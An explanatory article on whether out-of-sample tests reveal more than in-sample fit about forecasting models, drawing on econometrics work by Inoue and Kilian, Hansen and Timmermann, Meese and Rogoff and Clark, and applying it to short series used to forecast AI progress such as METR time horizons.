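# Whether out-of-sample tests reveal more than in-sample fit about forecasting models

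## Two ways to test a forecasting model

A forecasting model is a rule, usually an equation with a few unknown numbers, that uses existing data to predict future data. Analysts judge these models in two broad ways. They can estimate the model on all their data and measure how closely it fits, with a penalty for complexity. Or they can estimate it on only the earlier data and score its predictions of the later data.

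Many applied forecasters trust only out-of-sample tests. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argued in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that these tests protect no better against false findings than in-sample tests do, and often miss real ones. Diebold (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, which carried some weight because he had co-invented one of the most popular tests for comparing forecasts. Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann are among those who defend part of the older case for out-of-sample tests. The debate developed in work on stock returns, exchange rates and inflation, but it applies equally to the short data series that people now use to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence.

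### Overfitting

Consider an invented series of ten yearly readings: 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 9, 8, 10 and 12. A straight line has two coefficients, a level and a slope. Least squares, the standard method for choosing coefficients, minimizes the sum of the squared errors and gives a slope of about 1.03 a year. Every reading is within 1.2 of this line. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all ten readings, so it fits them more closely than the line does, with zero error.

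The two curves part company in year eleven. The line gives a forecast of 12.3, the polynomial a forecast of −473.

The readings look like a steady rise plus some random scatter. A line cannot bend to follow the scatter, but the polynomial follows all of it, and its bends grow enormous past the last data point. Raising the sixth reading by 1 raises the line's forecast for year eleven by 0.13 and the polynomial's by 252. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the model matches accidents of the sample, which will not recur.

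A ninth-degree polynomial is an extreme case, but milder versions are common. Adding a coefficient to a least-squares model never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, and nearly always improves it, even when the coefficient belongs to an irrelevant variable. Fit alone therefore cannot determine which model to believe, and nobody in the dispute proposes that it should. Those who favour using all the data correct for complexity. Some use scores such as AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each estimated parameter, and others use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to all the data, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters.

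### Three kinds of test

*In-sample fit* is how closely a model matches the data the analyst used to estimate it. The line's average squared miss over the ten readings, 0.48, measures in-sample fit.

In a *pseudo-out-of-sample test*, or backtest, the analyst sets aside the later part of the data already collected, fits the model to the earlier part and scores its forecasts of the later part. Diebold almost always writes "pseudo" in brackets before "out-of-sample". The word applies because the analyst has usually looked at the whole series, including the data withheld from the estimation, before choosing what kind of model to try. An analyst who has seen the ten readings above knows they rise roughly in a line, and is unlikely to backtest a model in which they fall. Inoue and Kilian add that after the test the analyst knows every model's "out-of-sample" score and can go back and try another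 model, which makes data mining possible (trying many specifications and reporting the best without allowing for the search).

Later knowledge can also leak in when statistical agencies revise their figures, because a backtest on today's numbers may use values that nobody had at the time. Diebold points out that imitating real-time forecasting faithfully requires the figures as they stood at each date, which researchers who run backtests rarely use.

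A *genuine out-of-sample test* uses data that did not exist when the forecaster fixed the model and its forecast, so the data cannot have influenced either. But the forecaster has to wait for the data, and a single forecast of next year yields only one error.

### An expanding window, step by step

The *forecast origin* is the cutoff date for the data used to estimate the model. In the most common backtest, the analyst moves the origin forward one step at a time and re-estimates the model on all data up to each origin. This procedure uses an *expanding window*, and Inoue and Kilian call it recursive.

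In an out-of-sample test on the ten readings, the forecaster fits a line to the first six and uses it to forecast the seventh. The forecast is 7.8, and the actual reading is 9. The forecaster then adds the seventh reading to the estimation data, refits the line and forecasts the eighth, and so on through the tenth.

| Forecast origin | Readings used | Forecast of the next reading | Actual | Error |
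|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 1–6 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Year 7 | 1–7 | 9.4 | 8 | −1.4 |
| Year 8 | 1–8 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Year 9 | 1–9 | 10.8 | 12 | 1.2 |

The ten observations give four one-step forecast errors, with a mean square of 1.22, about two and a half times the in-sample figure of 0.48. The larger number is not necessarily the more accurate measure of how well the model forecasts.

Suppose the ten readings follow a straight line plus independent noise with variance σ². Over many such samples, the in-sample squared error averages 0.8σ², because least squares pulls the line towards the points used to fit it. This is too low as an estimate of the error in forecasting year eleven from all ten readings, which has an expected square of 1.47σ². The four squared backtest errors average 1.68σ², which is too high because they come from lines fitted to only six, seven, eight and nine readings,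 all of which forecast less accurately than the line fitted to all ten. The in-sample figure is much further off in this case, though a known correction for the two coefficients and the distance of the forecast would fix it.

A *rolling window* keeps the estimation period at a fixed length by dropping the oldest reading whenever it adds a new one. With a window of six, the last forecast uses readings four to nine and comes to 11.1, a little closer to the actual 12. Forecasters use rolling windows when they suspect that the relationship has changed and old data would make forecasts less accurate, but they lose useful data if it hasn't changed.

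In a *single split*, the analyst estimates the model once, on the first six readings, and uses those coefficients to forecast all four remaining years. The forecasts are 7.8, 8.7, 9.7 and 10.6. This is the simplest version of the test but also the most fragile. The result depends on one estimate and one cut, so an odd reading just before the cut can make a good model look bad.

Each of these choices can affect the test's result. In a review of out-of-sample testing, Tashman complained that researchers had considered which series and error measures to use but had never formally analysed how to set up the test, and that accuracy studies were hard to replicate as a result.

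### Does x help to predict y?

Most of the theory concerns one simple question. Given a series y that we want to forecast, does knowing some other variable x help? Inoue and Kilian's leading example is whether the ratio of dividends to share prices helps to predict stock returns. There are two candidate models:

$$\text{small:}\quad y_{t+1} = a + u_{t+1}$$

$$\text{large:}\quad y_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + u_{t+1}$$

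Here *a* and *b* are unknown coefficients and *u* is unpredictable noise. The models are *nested*, meaning the small one is the large one with *b* fixed at zero. The *null hypothesis* is that the true value of *b* is zero, which would make x useless.

The estimate of *b* will almost never be exactly zero, even if x is useless, because chance produces some correlation in any finite sample. A test therefore needs a *critical value*, a threshold for rejecting the null. In the usual in-sample test, the analyst divides the estimate of *b* by its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample) and rejects the null if the ratio, the t-statistic, is far enough from zero. In large samples, a threshold of 1.96 in either direction means that the analyst will reject the null by chance 5% of the time when x is useless.

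That 5% is the test's *nominal size*, the rate at which the analyst intends it to reject a true null. The actual rate, its *effective size*, can be higher if the critical value is wrong for the circumstances. Inoue and Kilian call a test unreliable when its effective size exceeds its nominal size.

*Power* is how often the test rejects a null that is false. Suppose x does matter, and the true *b* is twice the standard error. The 5% test will then detect the effect only about 52% of the time. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the standard error, which raises the power to about 98%. When a test with low power finds nothing, the analyst has learned very little.

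The out-of-sample version of the test puts the same question to the forecast errors. The analyst runs both models through a backtest and computes, for each date, the *loss differential*, the difference between the two forecasts' losses. With squared errors as the loss this is

$$d_t = e_{\text{small},t}^2 - e_{\text{large},t}^2.$$

A positive average favours the large model. But one forecast has to come out ahead in any given sample, even if the two are equally good in the long run. Diebold gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey with a mean squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether it is better or just lucky. So this test also needs a critical value. For nested models, the textbook value from the normal distribution is generally wrong, because both sets of forecasts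 use estimated coefficients and the theory has to allow for the errors in those estimates.

For the ten readings, let x be the year, so that the small model is a flat average and the large model is the line. In-sample, the estimated slope is 12 times its standard error, well above the critical value of 2.3 for a sample this small. In the expanding-window backtest, all four loss differentials are positive and average about 20. The dispute over methods is about weak and moderate patterns, because the choice hardly matters when a pattern is this strong.

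### What AI forecasters have to work with

The best-known series comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It tracks an AI's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the AI solves half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The horizon measures the difficulty of the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that it measures how long an AI can run unattended.

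*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that it doubled about every seven months across 13 models released since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer. Each point on the plot is an estimate from a curve fitted to one AI's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in that estimate. The trend over time that forecasters extend is a second model, fitted to these estimates.

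The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is a single ability score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the index can continue after AI systems have nearly solved any one benchmark. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it launched the index in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

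Both series can be tested against data that arrive after a forecast is made. On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of that year. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. No choice of window or split could have produced that result, because METR's estimate did not exist when Cotra made the guess.

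*Takeoff models* are quantitative models of how fast AI advances once AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes some in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. An analyst can compare such a model with the run-up to a takeoff, but has no series of past takeoffs to withhold from the model and then forecast.

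In each of these cases, the choice between the two methods depends on their size and power, and the same method may not be better on both. Size is how often a method leads an analyst to report a pattern, such as an acceleration in the time-horizon trend, when there is only noise. Power is how likely the method is to detect a real acceleration with the few data points that exist.

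## The case for judging models on data they were not fitted to

The case for out-of-sample tests begins with the worry that analysts who judge models by in-sample fit will keep reporting patterns that aren't there. James Stock and Mark Watson gave the usual remedy in their 2003 textbook *Introduction to Econometrics*: "The ultimate test of a forecasting model is its out-of-sample performance." They meant performance in real time, and described the pseudo-out-of-sample test as a way of simulating it. Hansen and Timmermann quote the line in their formal defence of the method, *Comment* (2015). Two older studies, one of advertising and one of exchange rates, strongly influenced the practice.

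### Advertising and consumer spending

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, asked whether changes in national advertising affect consumer spending. The two rise and fall together, but firms often set their advertising budgets as a share of sales, so either could be causing the other. The study used Granger's definition of causation, under which advertising causes consumption if forecasts based on the past of both series have a smaller mean squared error than forecasts based on past consumption alone.

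Ashley and colleagues had two reasons for testing this on later data. The first follows from the definition. A better fit over the whole sample shows that someone who knew the relationship at the start could have forecast better, but nobody knew it then. The second is data mining. Choosing the lags, transformations and terms to keep involves looking at the data many times, which leaves little independent information in the sample for testing the resulting model.

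"Advertising and Aggregate Consumption: An Analysis of Causality" (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) used the first 60 of 80 quarters of data, from 1956 to 1975, to build models and the last 20 to test their one-quarter-ahead forecasts. In a preliminary model of consumption, adding past advertising cut the in-sample error variance from 245 to 213, or 13%, but raised the mean squared error on the last 20 quarters from 261 to 290. Adding past consumption to the advertising model improved its fit by only 4%, yet reduced its later forecast errors by 17%, and by 26% in a refined version. An analyst who chose between the two relationships by in-sample fit would have picked the one that made later forecasts worse.

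Raw fit is an easy standard to beat, though, because it doesn't penalize extra coefficients. The advertising terms added three coefficients to the consumption model, and with 60 observations BIC would have excluded them, although AIC would have kept them. The positive finding was also shaky, since the improvement in the advertising forecasts was significant only at about the 9% level. Ashley and colleagues called this "hardly overwhelming evidence" and said they would hold back more than 20 quarters if they repeated the study.

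### Exchange rates and the random walk

The better-known case is *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983). Economists at the time had several structural models, which used equations derived from theory to explain exchange rates in terms of money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one model, trade balances. These models fitted the data of the 1970s reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff compared them with a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will not change.

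Their monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Starting in November 1976, they used an expanding window to forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead from each month. They also gave the structural models a large advantage by supplying the actual future values of the money supplies, interest rates and other inputs, so difficulty in predicting those inputs could not explain a failure.

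Even so, none of the models had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk at any horizon in the main comparison. The table gives the twelve-month errors, roughly in per cent, for a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced the money supplies with price levels because the demand for money had become unstable.

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson (flexible prices) | Dornbusch–Frankel (sticky prices) | Hooper–Morton (sticky prices and trade balances) |
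|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Other variants produced a few scattered wins, the sort one would expect after trying so many combinations of model, currency and horizon.

The meaning of the failure is less clear. A random walk has no coefficients to estimate, while the structural models have several, and errors in estimating them make forecasts worse even when the theory is right. Meese and Rogoff addressed this in a companion study by taking most of the coefficients from theory and earlier research and estimating only the intercept. The models still could not beat the random walk at horizons under a year, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation. But they did seem to do better at horizons beyond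 two years.

Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the structural models were not significantly better than the random walk. They did not show that the random walk was better, and a test with low power could miss a modest advantage for the structural models. The result is hard to dismiss because it lasted so long. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, was surprised that it still held for the major currencies some 25 years later, with far more data, at horizons of a month to a year. However, Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list several papers in which later models based on central banks' interest-rate rules beat the random walk out of sample.

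### What an estimated coefficient costs

Hansen and Timmermann see the handicap that Meese and Rogoff had to worry about as the main attraction of out-of-sample tests. Diebold had allowed that in small samples it might be "harder, if certainly not impossible, for data mining to trick" a backtest than a full-sample procedure. In their reply to him, Hansen and Timmermann worked out how much harder it is.

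Take *n* observations of y and *k* predictors, with independent normal noise of variance 1. To keep the algebra short, scale the predictors so that they are uncorrelated and the squares of each sum to one:

$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad X'X = I_k.$$

Least squares gives the estimate $\hat\beta = X'Y = \beta + z$, where $z = X'\varepsilon$. So *z* is the list of errors in the *k* coefficients, and each of these errors is an independent standard normal variable. With the true coefficients, the sum of squared errors would be $\varepsilon'\varepsilon$. With the estimated ones it is

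$$(\varepsilon - Xz)'(\varepsilon - Xz) = \varepsilon'\varepsilon - 2z'z + z'z = \varepsilon'\varepsilon - z'z.$$

The estimated model fits better than the true one by $z'z$, a sum of *k* squared standard normals. This gain therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom and mean *k*. The gain is the same whether the predictors matter or are all useless.

Now score the same estimates on a second sample, with the same predictor values but new noise $\varepsilon^*$:

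$$(\varepsilon^* - Xz)'(\varepsilon^* - Xz) = \varepsilon^{*\prime}\varepsilon^* + z'z - 2z'X'\varepsilon^*.$$

The last term averages zero because the new noise is independent of the old. That leaves a loss of $z'z$, which again averages *k*. The coefficient errors improved the score in the first sample because they came from its noise and so matched it, but they are unrelated to the noise in the second. The average gap between the two scores is 2*k*, which is the source of AIC's penalty.

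Suppose there are 50 observations and four useless predictors. A benchmark that ignores the predictors has an average sum of squared errors of 50, both on the data used to estimate the model and on new data. The model with all four predictors averages 46 on the estimation data and 54 on new data. By the same arithmetic, the straight line through ten readings, which averaged 0.8σ² in sample, would average 1.2σ² on ten new readings for the same years.

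Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, showed that the link is tighter than these averages suggest. Once the first sample is drawn, $z'z$ is fixed, and the expected loss on a new sample of the same size equals it. If luck has improved a model's fit by 9, the model should do 9 worse than the truth on new data. Hansen proved a large-sample version of this result for a broad class of estimation methods.

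### Searching for a winner

That matters most when an analyst tries many models. Among models of similar merit, the one that fits best probably owes the most to luck, and so is likely to forecast worst. Hansen calls this the winner's curse.

In one calculation, Hansen compared up to 20 useless one-predictor models on samples where the benchmark's sum of squared errors averages 100. A single model chosen in advance averages about 101 on new data. The model with the best AIC score out of 20 averages about 105, so an analyst would do better here to pick a model at random. The winner's AIC score implies an average of only about 97, because AIC adjusts for the estimated coefficient but not for the search across models.

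Hansen found the same pattern in real data, using 131 American macroeconomic series. For each, he started from a small model that forecast a year ahead and added whichever of 260 candidate variables most improved the fit over 1960–1994. For the unemployment rate, the extra variable cut the mean squared error from 1.02 to 0.55 in that period but raised it from 0.26 to 0.56 in the later data. The added variable worsened the forecasts for seven of the nine series that Hansen reports individually.

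Hansen and Timmermann measured how much searching across models can inflate false discoveries in both in-sample and out-of-sample tests. They simulated 100,000 samples of 50 observations in which none of the predictors had any forecasting value. For each sample, they estimated every model that used exactly *k* of *K* candidate predictors and checked whether the best one beat the benchmark by more than a fixed threshold. The threshold was the usual 5% critical value for a single model with *k* predictors, which is 3.84 for one predictor and 9.49 for four.

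The in-sample false discovery rate is 5% when the pool holds just enough predictors for one model, and it rises above 70% when the pool holds 25 (*K* = 25). With one predictor per model, for example, 25 independent tests at 5% give a 72% chance of at least one false discovery. The out-of-sample rate starts far lower. With four predictors per model, it reaches 5% only when the pool holds 20 predictors, which means trying 4,845 models.

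The protection is much weaker for small models. The formula above implies that a single useless predictor passes the out-of-sample threshold about 0.6% of the time, so searching roughly eight candidates, rather than thousands, is enough to raise the chance that at least one passes to 5%. With 25 candidates the chance is about 15%, which is still far below 72%.

The four-predictor result also depends on a very strict out-of-sample test. Its threshold is nominally 5%, but a single useless model with four predictors, chosen in advance, would pass less than once in 2,000 tries. An analyst could make false discoveries just as rare in-sample by raising the threshold there. The simulation also favors the out-of-sample test by estimating the models on one set of 50 observations and scoring them on another, whereas an analyst with only 50 observations would have to split them between the two tasks.

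Hansen and Timmermann concede much of this. Their argument assumes that analysts use standard critical values, and they accept that it is "clearly not as forceful" if the test compensates larger models for their extra coefficients, as Todd Clark and Kenneth West recommend. They also warn that an analyst who tries several split dates can reintroduce the false discoveries, and they agree that out-of-sample tests have little power to show whether a coefficient is zero.

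*Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) defends the practice on different grounds. It considers regressions in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of observations, so more data never eliminates the overfitting. In that setting, an out-of-sample test, unlike standard full-sample tests, still allows inference about the estimated models' future accuracy.

### Keeping the hidden data out of the search

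Hansen and Timmermann's argument relies on a handicap that disappears when critical values allow for the larger model's extra coefficients. Clark used such values in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?* (2000; published in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2004) and still found that out-of-sample comparisons gave some protection against overfitting.

Clark simulated a series that depended only on its own previous value and noise, then ran a model-building routine with up to 20 irrelevant variables as candidates. The routine started with all of them and dropped the least significant, one at a time, until every remaining variable passed a significance test. With ten candidates and a 10% significance level, it kept at least one irrelevant variable in about 70% of the simulations. With 20 candidates, it did so in 92%.

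Whenever the routine kept any variables, Clark backtested the chosen model against the simple one using four tests at a nominal 5% level. Two compare mean squared errors, and the other two are encompassing tests, which check whether the larger model's forecasts contain information that the smaller model's lack. The first two columns of figures show how often each test wrongly favored the model with useless variables, given ten candidates, 100 observations for estimation and 20 for the backtest. The last column comes from simulations in which one variable did matter and the routine had found the right model.

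| Test | False positives, search on first 100 observations | False positives, search on all 120 | Real effects detected, search on first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, regression version | 4.6% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Encompassing, regression version | 8.1% | 30.3% | 34.6% |
| Squared error, F-type | 11.9% | 40.6% | 46.0% |
| Encompassing, newer version | 20.2% | 50.6% | 60.7% |

The best test was about as reliable as claimed when the routine chose variables without using the last 20 observations. When the routine used all 120 observations to choose them, the test was wrong more than four times as often. Re-estimating the coefficients on the first 100 observations did not fix this, because the last 20 had already influenced the choice of variables. Clark notes that many researchers use the full sample to choose their variables.

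The last column is less encouraging, because the test with the fewest false positives missed a real effect about four times in five. The test that detected real effects most often also produced the most false positives. Clark describes the power as relatively good, but the comparison was with an ordinary significance test on the 20 held-out observations alone, which is a low standard. Clark also mentions an alternative from Michael Lovell that needs no held-out data. Under Lovell's rule, an analyst who searches over *N* variables and wants a 5% false-positive rate should test each at 5%/*N*. This rule also controlled overfitting in Clark's simulations.

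### Reporting both results

Hansen and Timmermann want researchers to report both in-sample and out-of-sample results and compare them, because the comparison can expose a false finding that either would miss alone. Good in-sample fit followed by poor forecasts is the familiar sign of overfitting. Citing Hansen's work, they also warn that good out-of-sample results are more likely to be spurious when the same model fits poorly in-sample. A stable relationship should appear in both the earlier and the later data. If it appears only in the test period, which is usually the shorter of the two, the more likely explanations are luck or a change in the relationship.

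## Inoue and Kilian's argument that splitting the sample loses power

Inoue and Kilian argued that when a predictor fits well in-sample and then forecasts badly, the predictor may be real, and the out-of-sample test may have missed it because splitting the sample threw away information. Most researchers suspect overfitting in such cases. Inoue and Kilian made their argument in two working papers in 2002 and then in volume 23 of *Econometric Reviews*.

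Inoue and Kilian argue, roughly, that a test is unreliable only if it rejects a true null too often. Irrelevant variables don't make in-sample tests do this, while undisclosed searching makes both in-sample and out-of-sample tests do it. Critical values that allow for the search make both kinds of test reliable again, so they conclude that the choice depends on power, which is usually higher for in-sample tests.

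### What makes a test unreliable

The claim about irrelevant variables holds because t-tests and F-tests allow for the improvement in fit that such variables produce. Hansen and Timmermann's algebra shows that *k* irrelevant predictors improve the fit by *k* on average, but the improvement that a 5% test requires also rises with the number of predictors, from 3.84 for one to 18.3 for ten. An analyst who adds ten irrelevant predictors and tests them together will therefore be wrong only 5% of the time.

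Searching does raise the error rate, even when nobody cheats. The rate rises if several researchers each try one predictor and journals print only the significant results.

The contested step in the argument is the claim that searching harms out-of-sample tests in the same way. Clark's simulations show that this does not always happen, since the best of Clark's tests stayed reliable when the search did not use the held-out data. Inoue and Kilian point out that a related method by Michael McCracken, for testing models selected by a search, assumes that nobody changes the model after seeing the out-of-sample result. This assumption excludes the practice that worried them. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, considered such reuse of data "practically unavoidable" with time series, since there is usually only one history to study.

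### Critical values that allow for a search

An analyst who tries *M* predictors and reports the best one should compare it with the best of *M* useless predictors. Inoue and Kilian therefore take the largest statistic across all the candidates:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{j=1,\dots,M}\ \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat u_{0,t}^2 - \hat u_{j,t}^2\right)}{\hat\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\hat u_0$ stands for the small model's errors, $\hat u_j$ for the errors of the larger model that adds candidate *j*, and $\hat\sigma_j^2$ for the larger model's error variance. When each candidate is a single variable, each ratio is approximately a squared t-statistic.

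The critical value rises with the number of candidate predictors. For a two-sided 5% test, the t-statistic must exceed 1.96 in absolute value for one predictor, 2.24 for the better of two independent predictors and 3.08 for the best of 25. The increase is smaller when the candidates are correlated, because testing two nearly identical predictors is almost the same as testing one. The exact value depends on all the correlations among the candidates, so analysts usually find it by simulation.

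White's "reality check" adjusts out-of-sample tests for the search over many models. The analyst computes each model's average loss differential against a benchmark and records the largest. They then build many artificial histories by drawing random blocks of dates from the real one, using the same dates for every model to preserve the correlations between models. In each artificial history, they subtract each model's actual average from its new average, so that no model has a true advantage, and again record the largest result. The largest actual differential is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the artificial ones. White's theory assumes that the statistics are approximately normal, which is generally false for nested models, so Inoue and Kilian derived the distribution of the maximum for that case.

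To correct for a search over many models, the analyst has to know which ones were tried. Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the reality check to rules for trading shares on past price patterns, using 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index. An earlier study had examined 26 such rules. The new study added many more to cover the full set traders had drawn on, because a correction for 26 rules would be too small if people had tried hundreds.

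Inoue and Kilian's version also requires linear models, because a fixed set of predictors yields a finite number of linear regressions that the analyst can list. If the models may take any nonlinear form, the list is infinite and the method can't produce a critical value. Inoue and Kilian remark that, as of 2002, no empirical study had used such critical values for these tests.

### The power study

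With reliable tests on both sides, Inoue and Kilian compared power by simulation. The small model was a constant. The large one added a single predictor that carried over 90% of its value from one period to the next, about as persistent as the predictors in studies of exchange rates. They set the true coefficient to

$$\beta = \frac{c}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *T* is the number of observations and *c* ran from 0.5 to 5. Any reasonable test will eventually find an effect of fixed size if the sample keeps growing, so the effect has to shrink with the sample for the comparison to mean anything. At *c* = 5 the coefficient is about 3.6 standard errors from zero, and in-sample tests find it nearly every time.

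Inoue and Kilian compared two in-sample tests, a one-sided t-test and an F-test, with four out-of-sample tests: a comparison of squared errors and an encompassing test, each with a single split and with an expanding window. The first estimate used 30% to 70% of the data. They ran all tests at the 10% level, with 20,000 draws for each setting.

Without data mining, both in-sample tests had more power than every out-of-sample test at every setting. The one-sided t-test had the larger advantage because it can use the expected sign of a coefficient. Economic theory often predicts that sign. For example, a currency above its equilibrium value should fall. The out-of-sample tests check only whether the larger model forecasts better, and Inoue and Kilian knew of none that could use the expected sign.

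Inoue and Kilian then gave the analyst two independent candidates, one predictive and one useless, and used critical values that accounted for choosing between them. The one-sided t-test still had the most power in every case. The F-test still had more power than the single-split tests, but whether it had more than the expanding-window tests depended on the size of the effect and where the sample was split. Inoue and Kilian say they can give no general recommendation between the F-test and the expanding-window tests. These results also come from a very small search, with only two candidates.

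### Where the power goes

A later result explains the loss. Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that a common expanding-window test is equivalent to the difference between two in-sample statistics. With one extra predictor, constant noise variance and a large sample, the out-of-sample statistic is approximately

$$t_{\text{full}}^2 - t_{\text{early}}^2 + \log \rho$$

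where $\rho$ is the share of the data in the first estimation period, $t_{\text{full}}$ is the predictor's t-statistic on all the data and $t_{\text{early}}$ is its t-statistic on that first period alone. The test subtracts whatever evidence the early data contained.

Suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 on the full sample and 2.2 on the first half. The in-sample test rejects the null with a p-value of about 1%. The out-of-sample statistic is 6.25 − 4.84 − 0.69, or 0.72, which is below its 5% critical value of about 1.56. An analyst who relied only on the out-of-sample test would report that the predictor had failed, even though the relationship is present in both halves of the data.

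The same formula gives the power of each test. The table takes the case of a true coefficient twice its full-sample standard error.

| Test at the 5% level | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| In-sample t-test, one-sided | 64% |
| In-sample t-test, two-sided | 52% |
| Expanding window, first estimate on 30% of the data | 44% |
| Expanding window, first estimate on 50% of the data | 40% |
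| Expanding window, first estimate on 70% of the data | 35% |

The loss is moderate for an early split and grows as the split moves later. Diebold took the result as bad news for backtesting, which in these settings comes at "high cost (power reduction) and delivers no extra benefit". Diebold (2017) also welcomed work by Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright that describes precisely how backtests waste information when analysts use them to choose a model. Hirano and Wright found that bagging, which averages results over many resampled versions of the data, can recover much of the loss.

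### Small samples

Inoue and Kilian acknowledge that all of this is large-sample theory. For small samples they rely on Kilian and Taylor's *Why is it So Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast* (2001, published in a journal in 2003), which returns to Meese and Rogoff's puzzle with 104 quarters of data and a different model. In this model, exchange rates drift back towards the level that relative prices imply, but only weakly when they are close to it. Kilian and Taylor estimate that a 20% deviation halves in four or five quarters, while a 1% deviation takes three or four years.

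They calculated critical values by bootstrap, simulating many histories in which the exchange rate is a random walk. In a check on artificial random-walk data covering 104 quarters, the in-sample and out-of-sample tests both rejected the true null close to the intended 10% of the time. In their other simulations, the out-of-sample tests had much less power than the in-sample tests. On the real data, the in-sample tests found predictability two or three years ahead for six of seven countries. Expanding-window forecasts that started from 32 quarters also suggested predictability, but could not establish it "beyond a reasonable doubt".

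This fits the low-power explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the power simulations assume that exchange rates follow the kind of model that Kilian and Taylor fitted. Other researchers had also run similar long-horizon regressions with other economic variables, without much success. The bootstrap doesn't account for those attempts, though by Inoue and Kilian's own standard it probably should.

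In-sample tests also have a small-sample problem. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, note that ordinary regressions can be badly biased when a predictor is very persistent and its surprises are correlated with those in the series it predicts. The dividend–price ratio, Inoue and Kilian's leading example, has both properties. With such a predictor, a standard t-test can reject a true null too often even without data mining.

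Inoue and Kilian are more confident about bootstrap methods in their published article than in the July 2002 draft. In the draft they only conjectured that these methods would deal with small samples, but in a footnote to the published version they say the methods can "effectively" eliminate size distortions. They also extend the argument to benchmarks that misdescribe a series' own dynamics or miss a structural change. Their claim about power is a little more cautious than in the second working paper, from November 2002. In that paper's abstract they said without qualification that in-sample tests have higher power, and in the published abstract they added "in many situations". They kept their conclusion that in-sample results "will typically be more credible".

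### Searching over the split date

An out-of-sample test also lets the analyst search over where to split the sample. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) calculated how often a nominal 5% test rejects if someone keeps the model fixed, tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the most favourable result. The rate is 15% with one useless extra predictor and nearly 22% with five.

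Searching over late splits raises the false-rejection rate most. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to push it above 10%. Power is highest for early splits, so the common practice of keeping a short test period at the end combines low power with the greatest risk of false rejection when researchers search for a split. Hansen and Timmermann propose taking the smallest p-value over all the splits and holding it to a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, that p-value must fall below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

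Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied the equivalent problem for estimation windows. In simulations with 200 observations, searching every window length from 30 to 170 raised the false-rejection rate of nominal 5% tests to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the test. Trying only five lengths raised it to about 13–15%.

They propose computing the test at every length in the range, then comparing either the largest statistic or the average with critical values made for that purpose. For two non-nested models (neither a special case of the other), the 5% threshold for the largest statistic is 2.75 instead of 1.96. The table shows how often each approach detected an effect that was present only in the first 120 of the 200 observations.

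| What the test compares | Fixed window of 40 | Fixed window of 160 | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nested models | 99.5% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Two non-nested models | 51.8% | 4.2% | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Forecast errors with an average of zero | 35.2% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 5.9% |

The correction causes no noticeable loss of power for nested models here, but in the other two cases an analyst who had fixed on a window of 40 would have done much better, and one who had fixed on 160 would have found almost nothing. Nobody knows in advance which window will work best. The effects here also disappear partway through the sample, which favours short windows.

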